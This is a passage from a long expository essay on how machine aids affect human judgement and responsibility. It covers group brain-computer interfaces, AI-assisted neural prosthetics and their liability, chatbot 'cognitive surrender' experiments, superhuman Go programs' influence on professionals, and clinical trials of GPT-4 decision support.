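The method could probably do better if it weighted each vote by the logarithm of its odds, the usual statistical rule for independent judges. If one person who saw a helmet had a 90% chance of being right and two who saw a cap had a 60% chance each, the current formula would give 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the answer would be "cap". But if those estimates are accurate, the three err independently and helmets are as common as caps, the odds on a helmet are 9 × ⅔ × ⅔, or 4 to 1, and the logarithmic rule would answer "helmet".

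### A group answer at any moment

Stating one's confidence takes a few seconds, which a sentry may not have. The "anytime" version therefore gives the fastest member's answer as the group's first answer, as soon as that person clicks. Every tenth of a second, the computer adds any new votes and recalculates the weights of members who have since stated their confidence. After 700 milliseconds, for example, a group of four might have three votes, one of them with a stated confidence.

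In groups of two to eight, the version that used all three kinds of information was significantly more accurate than a majority vote in both tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' graphs for groups of two to five show accuracy rising quickly after the first click and then levelling off, usually before everyone has answered, so a group could stop early and lose little accuracy. Majority voting sometimes became less accurate as more votes came in, because the best performers were often the fastest and the later votes of weaker members counted just as much.

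The interface showed its largest advantage over majority voting in pairs, though, where voting is a weak baseline. When two people disagree, a majority rule has to choose at random, so a pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average. Larger groups gain a lot of accuracy from voting alone. Three people who are each right 80% of the time and err independently would reach about 90% by majority vote, and five would reach 94%.

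A fairer comparison is with a computer that weights votes by response time and stated confidence, without EEG. Adding EEG still improved performance in groups of two to eight in the corridor task, and in most of those sizes in the outpost task. But the gain was modest, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that where no EEG equipment is available, response times alone could be used with a small loss of performance. The p-values for all these comparisons are very small, but every group in a task was drawn from the same ten people (there are 252 ways to choose five of them), so the p-values are weak evidence about how another ten people would perform.

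### What the Essex interface improves

The interface improved how the group's judgements were combined. It did not help any participant see more clearly or decide sooner. Participants worked alone, and the researchers assembled the groups afterwards by computer. The groups decided faster because they did not have to wait for their slowest member.

A better way of combining answers may be good enough for an army, because it improves the decision when the group's answer determines what happens next. It is less clear that real guards would behave like the simulated ones. Someone who knew that quick answers carried more weight might click sooner to gain influence, which would make response time a poorer guide to who was right.

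*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017) suggests that letting the guards talk to each other could make them less accurate. Participants looked for a polar bear among penguins. Some worked alone, while others worked in pairs, in separate rooms, and saw their partner's answer and confidence after each trial. Individual error rates were almost 50% higher among those who communicated and, unlike for those who worked alone, their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Different people took part in the two versions, which may explain some of the gap, and seeing a partner's answer for two seconds is much less than a conversation. Still, the result fits with the finding by Berger and colleagues that tie-breakers who had not seen the AI's answer made good use of their independence.

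A more basic limit is that the experimenters set the correct answers. They had drawn the helmets and caps themselves, so they could label every answer right or wrong and train the software on those labels. Even at the outpost, knowing that a man is wearing a helmet does not settle whether to shoot him. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say they are extending the work, in a joint US and UK defence research programme, to decisions that may have no correct answer. It is hard to see what labels the software could be trained on for those decisions.

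They also acknowledge that participants sat in a comfortable chair, and that strenuous exercise or severe fatigue would probably make the EEG unusable. They argue that, for ethical reasons, a person must remain involved in military decisions that could kill, even though automatic image recognition might look like a better solution. On this argument, the guards are there partly to take responsibility, so it is important to know whether they can.

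### An interface that infers the goal

For a paralysed user, the difficulty is usually in acting on a decision, and the new interfaces help by guessing what the user has decided to do. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Four people wore an EEG cap, and software translated their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second AI system observed these movements through a camera, inferred where the person was trying to move the cursor or arm, and helped them move it there.

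In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set places on a table. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the AI increased the rate of reaching cursor targets 2.1-fold for healthy participants and 3.9-fold for the one paralysed participant. He could not complete the block task without the AI. With it, he finished in about six and a half minutes, with a 93% success rate.

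These effects are large, but they were found in very few people. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the experiment had a single patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life. The patient was paralysed from the waist down and so could probably still use a mouse. The experiment therefore does not show how well the system would serve people who cannot.

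The result also concerns action more than judgement. The experimenters told participants which targets to reach, so there was no decision for the AI to improve. If the AI guessed correctly, it helped the user in roughly the same way as the screen helped Engelbart's architect, which saved him from measuring a distance by hand or let him do something he otherwise could not have done.

### When help replaces the intention

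Fernández says the assistance does not take control away from the user. That is plausible when the goal is obvious, but the assistance might take control from a user who wants something unexpected. A task in which the experimenters choose the goals is a poor test of Fernández's claim.

A user might want a brain-controlled arm to pick up a phone that is next to a glass. The system combines the brain signal with what people usually reach for. Past choices put the odds at 9 to 1 for the glass, while the noisy brain signal favours the phone by 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 1 for the glass, so the arm picks up the glass. This resembles the head start that a recommendation gives to one answer in the drift-diffusion model, except that here the machine acts before the person can consider anything further. The noisier the signal, the more often past choices determine what the arm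 picks up. People with the weakest signals therefore have the most to gain from such help and are also the most likely to have their intentions overridden.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NI-ACT*, measured how far the brain determines the goal when recordings from monkeys' brains direct a simulated robot arm towards one of three coloured cubes. They trained the arm on every scene three times, once with each cube as the target, so the picture alone gave it only a one in three chance of choosing correctly. When they kept the scene the same but swapped in a brain recording from a trial with a different goal, the arm changed its behaviour to match. With the full pattern of brain activity, it lifted the intended cube in 81% of 132 new scenes, compared with 69% when software first reduced the activity to one of seven directions.

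The recordings came from monkeys in other experiments that never controlled the arm, so they could not signal when it made a mistake. This matters because the system reads the goal only once, at the start. A user who steers every movement can correct a mistake halfway, but this takes constant effort. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes work by Douglas and colleagues on interfaces ranging from direct neural control to stating a goal. Giving the robot more autonomy reduced users' workload without reducing accuracy. It would also give them fewer chances to notice that the robot had misread the goal, unless the design included a way to stop it.

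Li and colleagues could read a monkey's goal from activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, before the monkey received the signal to move. In one recording, the robot arm completed more grasps using this activity than using activity from after the signal. But the monkey was still holding the movement back when the earlier activity was recorded. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reports a worry that the normal route from brain to muscle filters out actions that people consider but do not carry out, and that an interface could bypass this filter.

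Machine assistance carries out a user's intention when the machine's actions change with what the user wants and the user can still cancel them. The machine can plan the arm's entire route to a glass, since few people choose the path of their own elbow when they reach for one.

With a speech interface, the user can check the result. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports on a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used implanted electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. Because only he knew what he had meant to say, his ratings are evidence of what he intended, which the block task could not provide.

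### Who answers for an act done through an interface

The other 8% is more than 14,000 sentences, or about twenty a day. Most were presumably harmless, but one might have been an insult or an instruction to a bank.

One view is that users are responsible for what they do through a brain-computer interface, as they are with any tool. Burwell and colleagues describe ethicists who compare the user to a driver, or to a dog owner who is responsible for what the dog does. Nijboer and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field, and most agreed that users are responsible for actions and messages produced with an interface. People who develop these devices have an interest in that answer, so the survey is weak evidence that most people outside the field share this view.

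The comparison with a dog owner works well when the user knows that the device makes mistakes and can check before acting. A user who sends a garbled message without reading it has been careless. The comparison works less well if the device acts on a passing thought. A dog owner can also keep the dog on a lead, whereas someone who is completely paralysed may have no way to speak without the device.

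Bublitz and colleagues describe the user's liability in more detail. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Livanis, Voultsos and colleagues, 2024) summarises their view that users can be liable for harmful acts they perform with the interface, for failing to prevent harm it causes, and for harm they could have foreseen when they chose to use it. Schönau proposes that liability should depend on how much control each type of interface gives the user.

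On this view, someone who steered the arm throughout would be responsible for knocking over the glass, while someone who only chose the glass would be responsible for that choice. But an AI helper's share of control over the movement can change from one second to the next, so a court would need a record of which parts came from the user and which from the AI.

If part of an action did not come from the user, that is a reason to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. Burwell and colleagues describe proposals to treat unintended actions as product flaws, with the manufacturer bearing the cost. Livanis and colleagues report that Davidoff doubts whether an interface's output reflects the user's full state of mind, since it records only a small part of the brain's activity. This doubt strengthens the case for holding the manufacturer responsible. In work by Vlek and colleagues, people sometimes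 believed that they had caused an action when they had not, so users cannot always tell whether an action came from them.

Manufacturers' advertising claims may cause them problems in court. Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, imagines a collision between two drivers who both wear devices that stimulate the brain to improve concentration. Smith argues that his device made him an especially careful driver. Jones argues that his device was influencing his brain, so he was not fully in control. If the manufacturer testifies that the device works, the testimony helps Smith but also supports Jones's claim that it was influencing his brain.

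Brain-to-brain interfaces make it even harder to divide responsibility between individuals. In 2022, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues gathered the views of 33 participants on military uses of AI to enhance people, reported in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025). They expected that brain-to-brain interfaces would not become a pressing issue for at least ten years, and asked whether a collective model of responsibility would suit these interfaces better than an individual one.

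The Essex vote raises a simple form of this problem. When one confident guard outvotes two doubtful ones, the group's answer is one that most of its members rejected. The guards can explain what they saw but not how their votes were weighted. It seems fair to hold them responsible for answering honestly, and to hold whoever adopted the voting rule responsible for how it uses their answers. Calling the responsibility collective without naming whoever adopted the rule could leave nobody accountable for the result.

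International rules do not yet settle these questions. Livanis and colleagues cite Moulin, who was pessimistic about an early agreement on a common framework for regulating interfaces. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, but it is not legally binding, so liability remains a matter for national law.

### Commanders who can see into soldiers' brains

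*Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022) discusses military interfaces that would monitor soldiers' stress and fatigue, let them control drones, or send information straight to their brains. Most of the cases are hypothetical, but they show how an interface could move responsibility up the chain of command.

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders can be responsible for some of their troops' war crimes if they knew, or should have known, that the troops were committing them or were about to. A live feed from soldiers' brains would increase what a commander should have known, but it is uncertain by how much, because most of the warnings might be false. If one soldier in 10,000 were about to commit a crime, and a monitor flagged 90% of such soldiers and 5% of the others, fewer than one in 500 of its alarms would be real. A commander who ignored an alarm would not obviously be negligent.

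Lubell and Al-Khateeb argue that if commanders could also intervene, by stimulating a soldier's brain or triggering the release of hormones, this might amount to giving an order. The commander would then share responsibility for the crime, and the soldier, who had less control, might be less culpable.

If an AI system sends its findings directly to a soldier's brain, the soldier would still formally make the decision, but might be unable to tell the machine's input from their own perceptions. Someone who reads a recommendation on a screen knows where it came from and can disagree with it. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that without that knowledge, the soldier's decision could amount to carrying out the AI's commands.

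Soldiers may also have little real choice about accepting such a device. Hereth and colleagues note that pressure from comrades or fear for their careers can push soldiers to agree without being ordered to, and that an army might later change the device's software without asking. An implant could also make it harder to surrender, because a soldier cannot lay down a transmitter inside the skull as they would a rifle. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that soldiers should be able to switch the interface off themselves, and that the enemy may need a way to check that they have.

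## Puzzle solvers and Go players: adopting a machine's answer or learning from it

People who use a chatbot can check its answer, reject it or never ask for it, unlike soldiers whose implants send findings straight to the brain. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with this freedom. In three experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, 1,372 people worked on short reasoning puzzles, most of them with a chatbot next to the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

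The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen might cost $11 together, with the notebook costing $10 more than the pen. The pen seems to cost $1, but it actually costs 50 cents. When people asked the chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) about a puzzle, it gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

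### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step of a problem but works out the rest themselves.

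The rise of 25 points and the fall of 15 cover every puzzle on which the chatbot was available, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes them as what happened when participants consulted it. People opened the chatbot on only about 53% of these puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that when people left the chatbot closed, they got a little under half of the puzzles right, much like those who had no chatbot. The effect of consulting it was therefore almost twice as large as the headline figures.

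The 80% figure, however, overstates how often the chatbot caused a mistake. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and those without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If the people who opened the chatbot were otherwise similar, it added roughly 26 errors per hundred puzzles. Because Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, they cannot separate people who changed their minds from those whose mistake the chatbot confirmed. They also infer surrender from the answer alone, so someone who worked carefully through the chatbot's explanation and was still fooled counts as having surrendered.

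Confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. Accuracy rose about half as much, from 46% to about 51% when averaged over right and wrong advice, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

### How reliable the chatbot has to be

These figures give a rough idea of when such a chatbot is worth having. Suppose that people get 46% right alone, 71% with a right chatbot and 31% with a wrong one, and that the chatbot is right a share q of the time. Their accuracy in per cent is then

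71q + 31(1 − q) = 31 + 40q

People's score with the chatbot, 31 + 40q, exceeds their unaided 46 once q passes 0.375, so a chatbot can help even if it is wrong more often than right. But the chatbot alone would score 100q, which is higher than 31 + 40q once q passes about 0.52. People and the chatbot together therefore outperform either alone only when q is between these two values, and few people would pay for a chatbot that inaccurate. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would score 67%, compared with 90% for the chatbot alone.

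Most of the missing 23 points come from people not consulting the chatbot, rather than from surrender. Someone who opened the chatbot on every puzzle and followed its answers at the rates in the first experiment would score up to 85%. People with a reliable chatbot would therefore lose more by not consulting it than by failing to check its answers.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, which they might not. Shaw and Nave also planted the errors, so their results don't measure how often current models make mistakes. Real errors also don't always match the answer people already find tempting.

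### A time limit, and a reward for being right

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. With the time limit, accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, people with the time limit still did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. The time limit did not reliably change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, although some people may have run out of time while typing.

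In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender, though they cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

People also became much better at solving the puzzles alone, and this changes what the result implies about the chatbot.

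| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot must be right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last column uses the same break-even calculation as before. A wrong chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by 12 points in the control group and 19 in the motivated group, because more of the motivated group would have found the answer themselves. The motivated group gained nothing from a chatbot that was right half the time, solving 63% of the puzzles with it and 64% without it. The break-even points are approximate because the figures for people working alone come from a single puzzle per person.

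The third experiment is also the best evidence that people do surrender. In the first experiment, participants had no reason to suspect the chatbot, and it is sensible to trust a tool that has usually been right elsewhere. In the third, the motivated group found out after each puzzle whether their answer was right, yet when they consulted the chatbot they still adopted more than half of its wrong answers.

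People who resisted the AI's wrong answers tended to trust AI less, enjoy effortful thinking more and score higher on a two-minute reasoning test. Across the three experiments, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it by about 4.4, while each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test cut those odds by almost two thirds. However, participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

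### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants could not decline a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always answered them wrongly. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

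In the next experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Money helped a little. People with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% when they could win or lose 10 cents on each one and were reminded of this every time. People without AI declined 41% under the same terms.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But people who settle for less evidence should be less confident in their answers, and these people reported far more confidence. They probably counted the AI's answer as strong evidence, which was reasonable if they had found chatbots reliable before. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to advice this bad cannot be sensible delegation, but the participants didn't know it was bad.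 Some newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, apart from the hardest one.

In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and people with no money at stake declined 1% of the questions instead of 35%. This matters for accountability. Someone who asks a chatbot and repeats its answer has control over the decision and could have checked the answer. Users still have that control when software displays an answer before they have thought about the question, but whoever chose that default made them less likely to use it. If whoever chose the default knew how often the advice was wrong and the users did not, it seems fair to hold that person responsible for some of the resulting mistakes.

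### Explanations that people can check

People catch more of a machine's errors when they can follow its reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. They selected questions so that the AI's own answers were right 60% of the time, so its errors were genuine. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, below the AI's 60%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The group with explanations accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones.

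Each group had only twenty people. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations improved on unassisted performance. Still, the 24-point difference between the two groups is large, and greater speed cannot explain it.

In a separate experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, but seeing an explanation did not raise it further. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. One likely reason the explanation did not improve accuracy is that a reader can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, whereas an explanation of a pattern is harder to check without solving the puzzle again. The AI model also differed between the verbal and visual puzzles, which may account for some of the difference in results.

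### New information, minus the cost of using it badly

Advice can make people worse off even when it contains real information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain this by splitting the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit = value of the new information − cost of using it badly

The first part is what an ideal reasoner who knew everything the person knows would gain by also seeing the machine's answer. It is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore useless advice. The second part is how far the person's decision falls short of the ideal reasoner's. The equation is exact for several standard measures of error, including squared error.

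A machine's accuracy is a poor guide to how much new information it provides, because that depends on what information the person already has. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, using independent evidence, it is 83%. But if the machine flags the patient by reading the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its agreement adds almost no information. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will put the chance of disease at 83% when the evidence supports little more than 6.5%.

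Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and it amounts to counting shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues model it by supposing that the person and the machine each average a number of equally reliable measurements, some of which they share. Let the person have n measurements and the machine k, with s in common. Leaving aside what the person believed beforehand, and setting the expected squared error of one measurement to 1, their formula for someone who ignores the overlap becomes

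error with advice = 1 / (n + k) + 2s / (n + k)²

The first term would be the whole error if nothing were shared, and the second is the error added by overlap. The table applies the formula to a person with four measurements.

| Machine's measurements | Shared with the person | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine | Ideal reasoner with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
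| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the machine has no measurement that the person lacks, and the person does worse by giving one measurement double weight. In the second, the machine's one new measurement helps more than the double-counting hurts, so the person with the machine does better than either alone. In the third, the machine already has everything the person knows, so the person can only add error, by counting their own four measurements again.

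Amin and colleagues prove that even a weak machine helps if the person already knows no more than half of its information. If the person knows more than half, the machine does harm until it is strong enough to compensate for the overlap. They conclude that if machines keep improving while people keep double-counting the shared information, the machine alone must eventually do best. This conclusion assumes that people never learn how much the machine's evidence overlaps with theirs, and that only error matters. An institution that needs someone to explain its decisions might reasonably accept the slightly higher error in the third row.

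Double-counting may also explain some of the confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A person who thinks the pen costs $1 may treat the chatbot's identical answer as independent support, although the experimenters chose that answer because people tend to think of it.

### Combining answers without giving advice

One way round the problem is to stop asking people to combine the evidence themselves. The tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated does it for them, by what amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and they err independently, then

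accuracy = m · (1 − (1 − h)²) + (1 − m) · h²

For a majority vote of two people and a machine to be right, at least one person must agree with the machine when it is right, and both must oppose it when it is wrong. The vote beats the machine alone only if the square of each person's odds of being right exceeds the machine's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so they can improve on a machine with odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. People who are right 60% of the time can improve on a machine with accuracy below about 69%.

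The real limits are probably lower, because people and machines often find the same cases difficult. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people answering independently often gave the same wrong answer. Keeping the judgements separate stops anyone from double-counting the machine's evidence, but a vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

The procedure helped weaker decision-makers most. Compared with ordinary advice, it improved results by 8 points when the first person came from the least accurate third, and by 1.9 points when they came from the most accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for breaking ties, since only a minority of cases need a tie-break. The procedure also did better than AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews that unaided people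 could hardly tell from real ones.

### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

All the experiments described so far measured people's answers while the machine was available. Professional Go shows what people can do unaided after having time to learn from a machine, because players may not consult a program during a tournament game. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and by the following year other superhuman programs were available. The aim of the game stayed the same, so better play has to come from better judgement, not from a change in what players wanted.

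Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after its move and after the player's actual move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

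The researchers scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the records. A game that first departs from the records at move 10, for example, scores 50.

The quality of Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Their play also became much more novel, as they began to leave known sequences earlier. The moves that departed from those sequences improved by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for all other moves. Small gains per move can add up, since each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves.

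The paper's title claims more about novelty than its evidence supports. Before 2016, the move that departed from the records was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the gap narrowed, but the move was still 0.09 points worse on average. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so the evidence that AI caused the improvement is mostly its timing. That timing is fairly persuasive, because the improvement followed 66 years with little change. The study used KataGo to judge moves. KataGo is much stronger than any human, so moves it rates highly are very likely to be good, even if players chose them by imitating programs. Game results could not have shown the improvement, because one professional's win is another's loss however well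 they both play.

### Memorised moves or learned principles

Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had not improved only by memorising the programs' moves. The improvement remained when they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left the known sequences. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had come before 2016. Players' novelty still rose by about as much, so they were not just repeating whole openings that the programs had invented.

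These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised complete sequences. They are weaker evidence against memorising shorter ones, because Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, which they can use even when the whole board is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its close second choice, or another program's first choice. But players still have to judge which corner sequence suits an unfamiliar board, and their improvement in so many situations suggests that they learned principles as well as moves.

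A Go player who understands why a program's move works can defend it and recognise when it no longer applies, while a puzzle solver who copied a machine's answer can only say where it came from. Any mistake the Go player later makes is their own, even though a program taught them the idea behind it.

### More complicated games, and perhaps more similar ones

A more recent analysis suggests that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension" in games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when settling one fight would affect many others. To measure it, they used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together.

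Tension in professional games was higher after 2016 than before, and closer to the level in games between strong programs. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since beginners produce more of it than random play does. But among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, so general improvement alone would not explain the rise among professionals. The professionals also played slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors had, and more often in contact with enemy stones, so they had not simply copied the programs' spacing of moves.

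The timing fits the title less well, because tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs were improving then, but the programs were still much weaker than professionals, and Shin and colleagues found little improvement in the quality of play in those years. Something other than superhuman AI may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may have accelerated it. Programs do not seem to make more errors as fights accumulate, but professionals still do, so professionals may have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they have learned to handle them.

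Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked exposure to AI with convergence on fewer patterns of play. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can leave the old sequences early and still make the same new moves as each other. Some narrowing began before superhuman programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which maps openings since 1600, reports that players in the internet era abandoned some known openings and concentrated on others.

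Professional Go players had strong reason to learn from the machine because they would have to play without it, and they had years to study their own games with it afterwards. Shaw and Nave's participants had seven puzzles in one session and no reason to expect another session. This contrast does not show that chatbots prevent learning. Testing that would require taking the chatbot away and giving the same people new puzzles. Regular use does not guarantee learning either, and Shaw and Nave cite evidence that some doctors became worse at unaided diagnosis after working with AI.

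## Doctors using language models and image-reading software

Researchers have tested machine advice on doctors more than on any other profession. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of such advice, 149 of them medical. Some recent trials recorded both how well doctors decided and how long they took, and a few followed the patients afterwards.

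### Two early trials of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use the language model GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Graders, who did not know which group each doctor was in, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final choice and the next tests to order.

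Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case instead of 565, but times varied so much that this could be chance too. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher gave it the same cases with a carefully worded prompt. That figure comes from only three runs through six cases, and doctors had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts.

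Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers often didn't open the chatbot, but all 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

The same group then studied decisions about treatment, which often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a lump in someone's lung, the best next step may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, or repeat scans for one with a short life expectancy. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors up to five such cases and scored their answers against lists written by expert panels. Doctors with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points and those without it 35.7%, a gap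 of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, which counts against the view that such tools only save time. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 gave doctors better information, because in the drift-diffusion model slower but more accurate decisions point to a higher threshold. Goh and colleagues similarly suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have acted as a "time out" in which doctors considered the patient's circumstances. Doctors without GPT-4 scored about 3.1 points a minute, and at that rate two extra minutes would add about six points, most of the gap between the groups. However, the last minutes on a case probably add fewer points than the first, so extra time alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

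Some of the gain may also come from longer answers. Graders gave credit for every acceptable point and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favours copying long chatbot answers. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as doctors who used it.

### What happened to patients in Kenya

Written cases cannot show whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool used the language model GPT-4o to check notes as an officer typed them, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer could ignore. The trial enrolled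 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and assistants telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

Six family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool improved the notes without saving time.

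Patients did not clearly do better with AI Consult. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had an illness the officer had missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

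The raw figures show more treatment failures with the tool and the adjusted figures show fewer, probably because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the first clinic for some other reason, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

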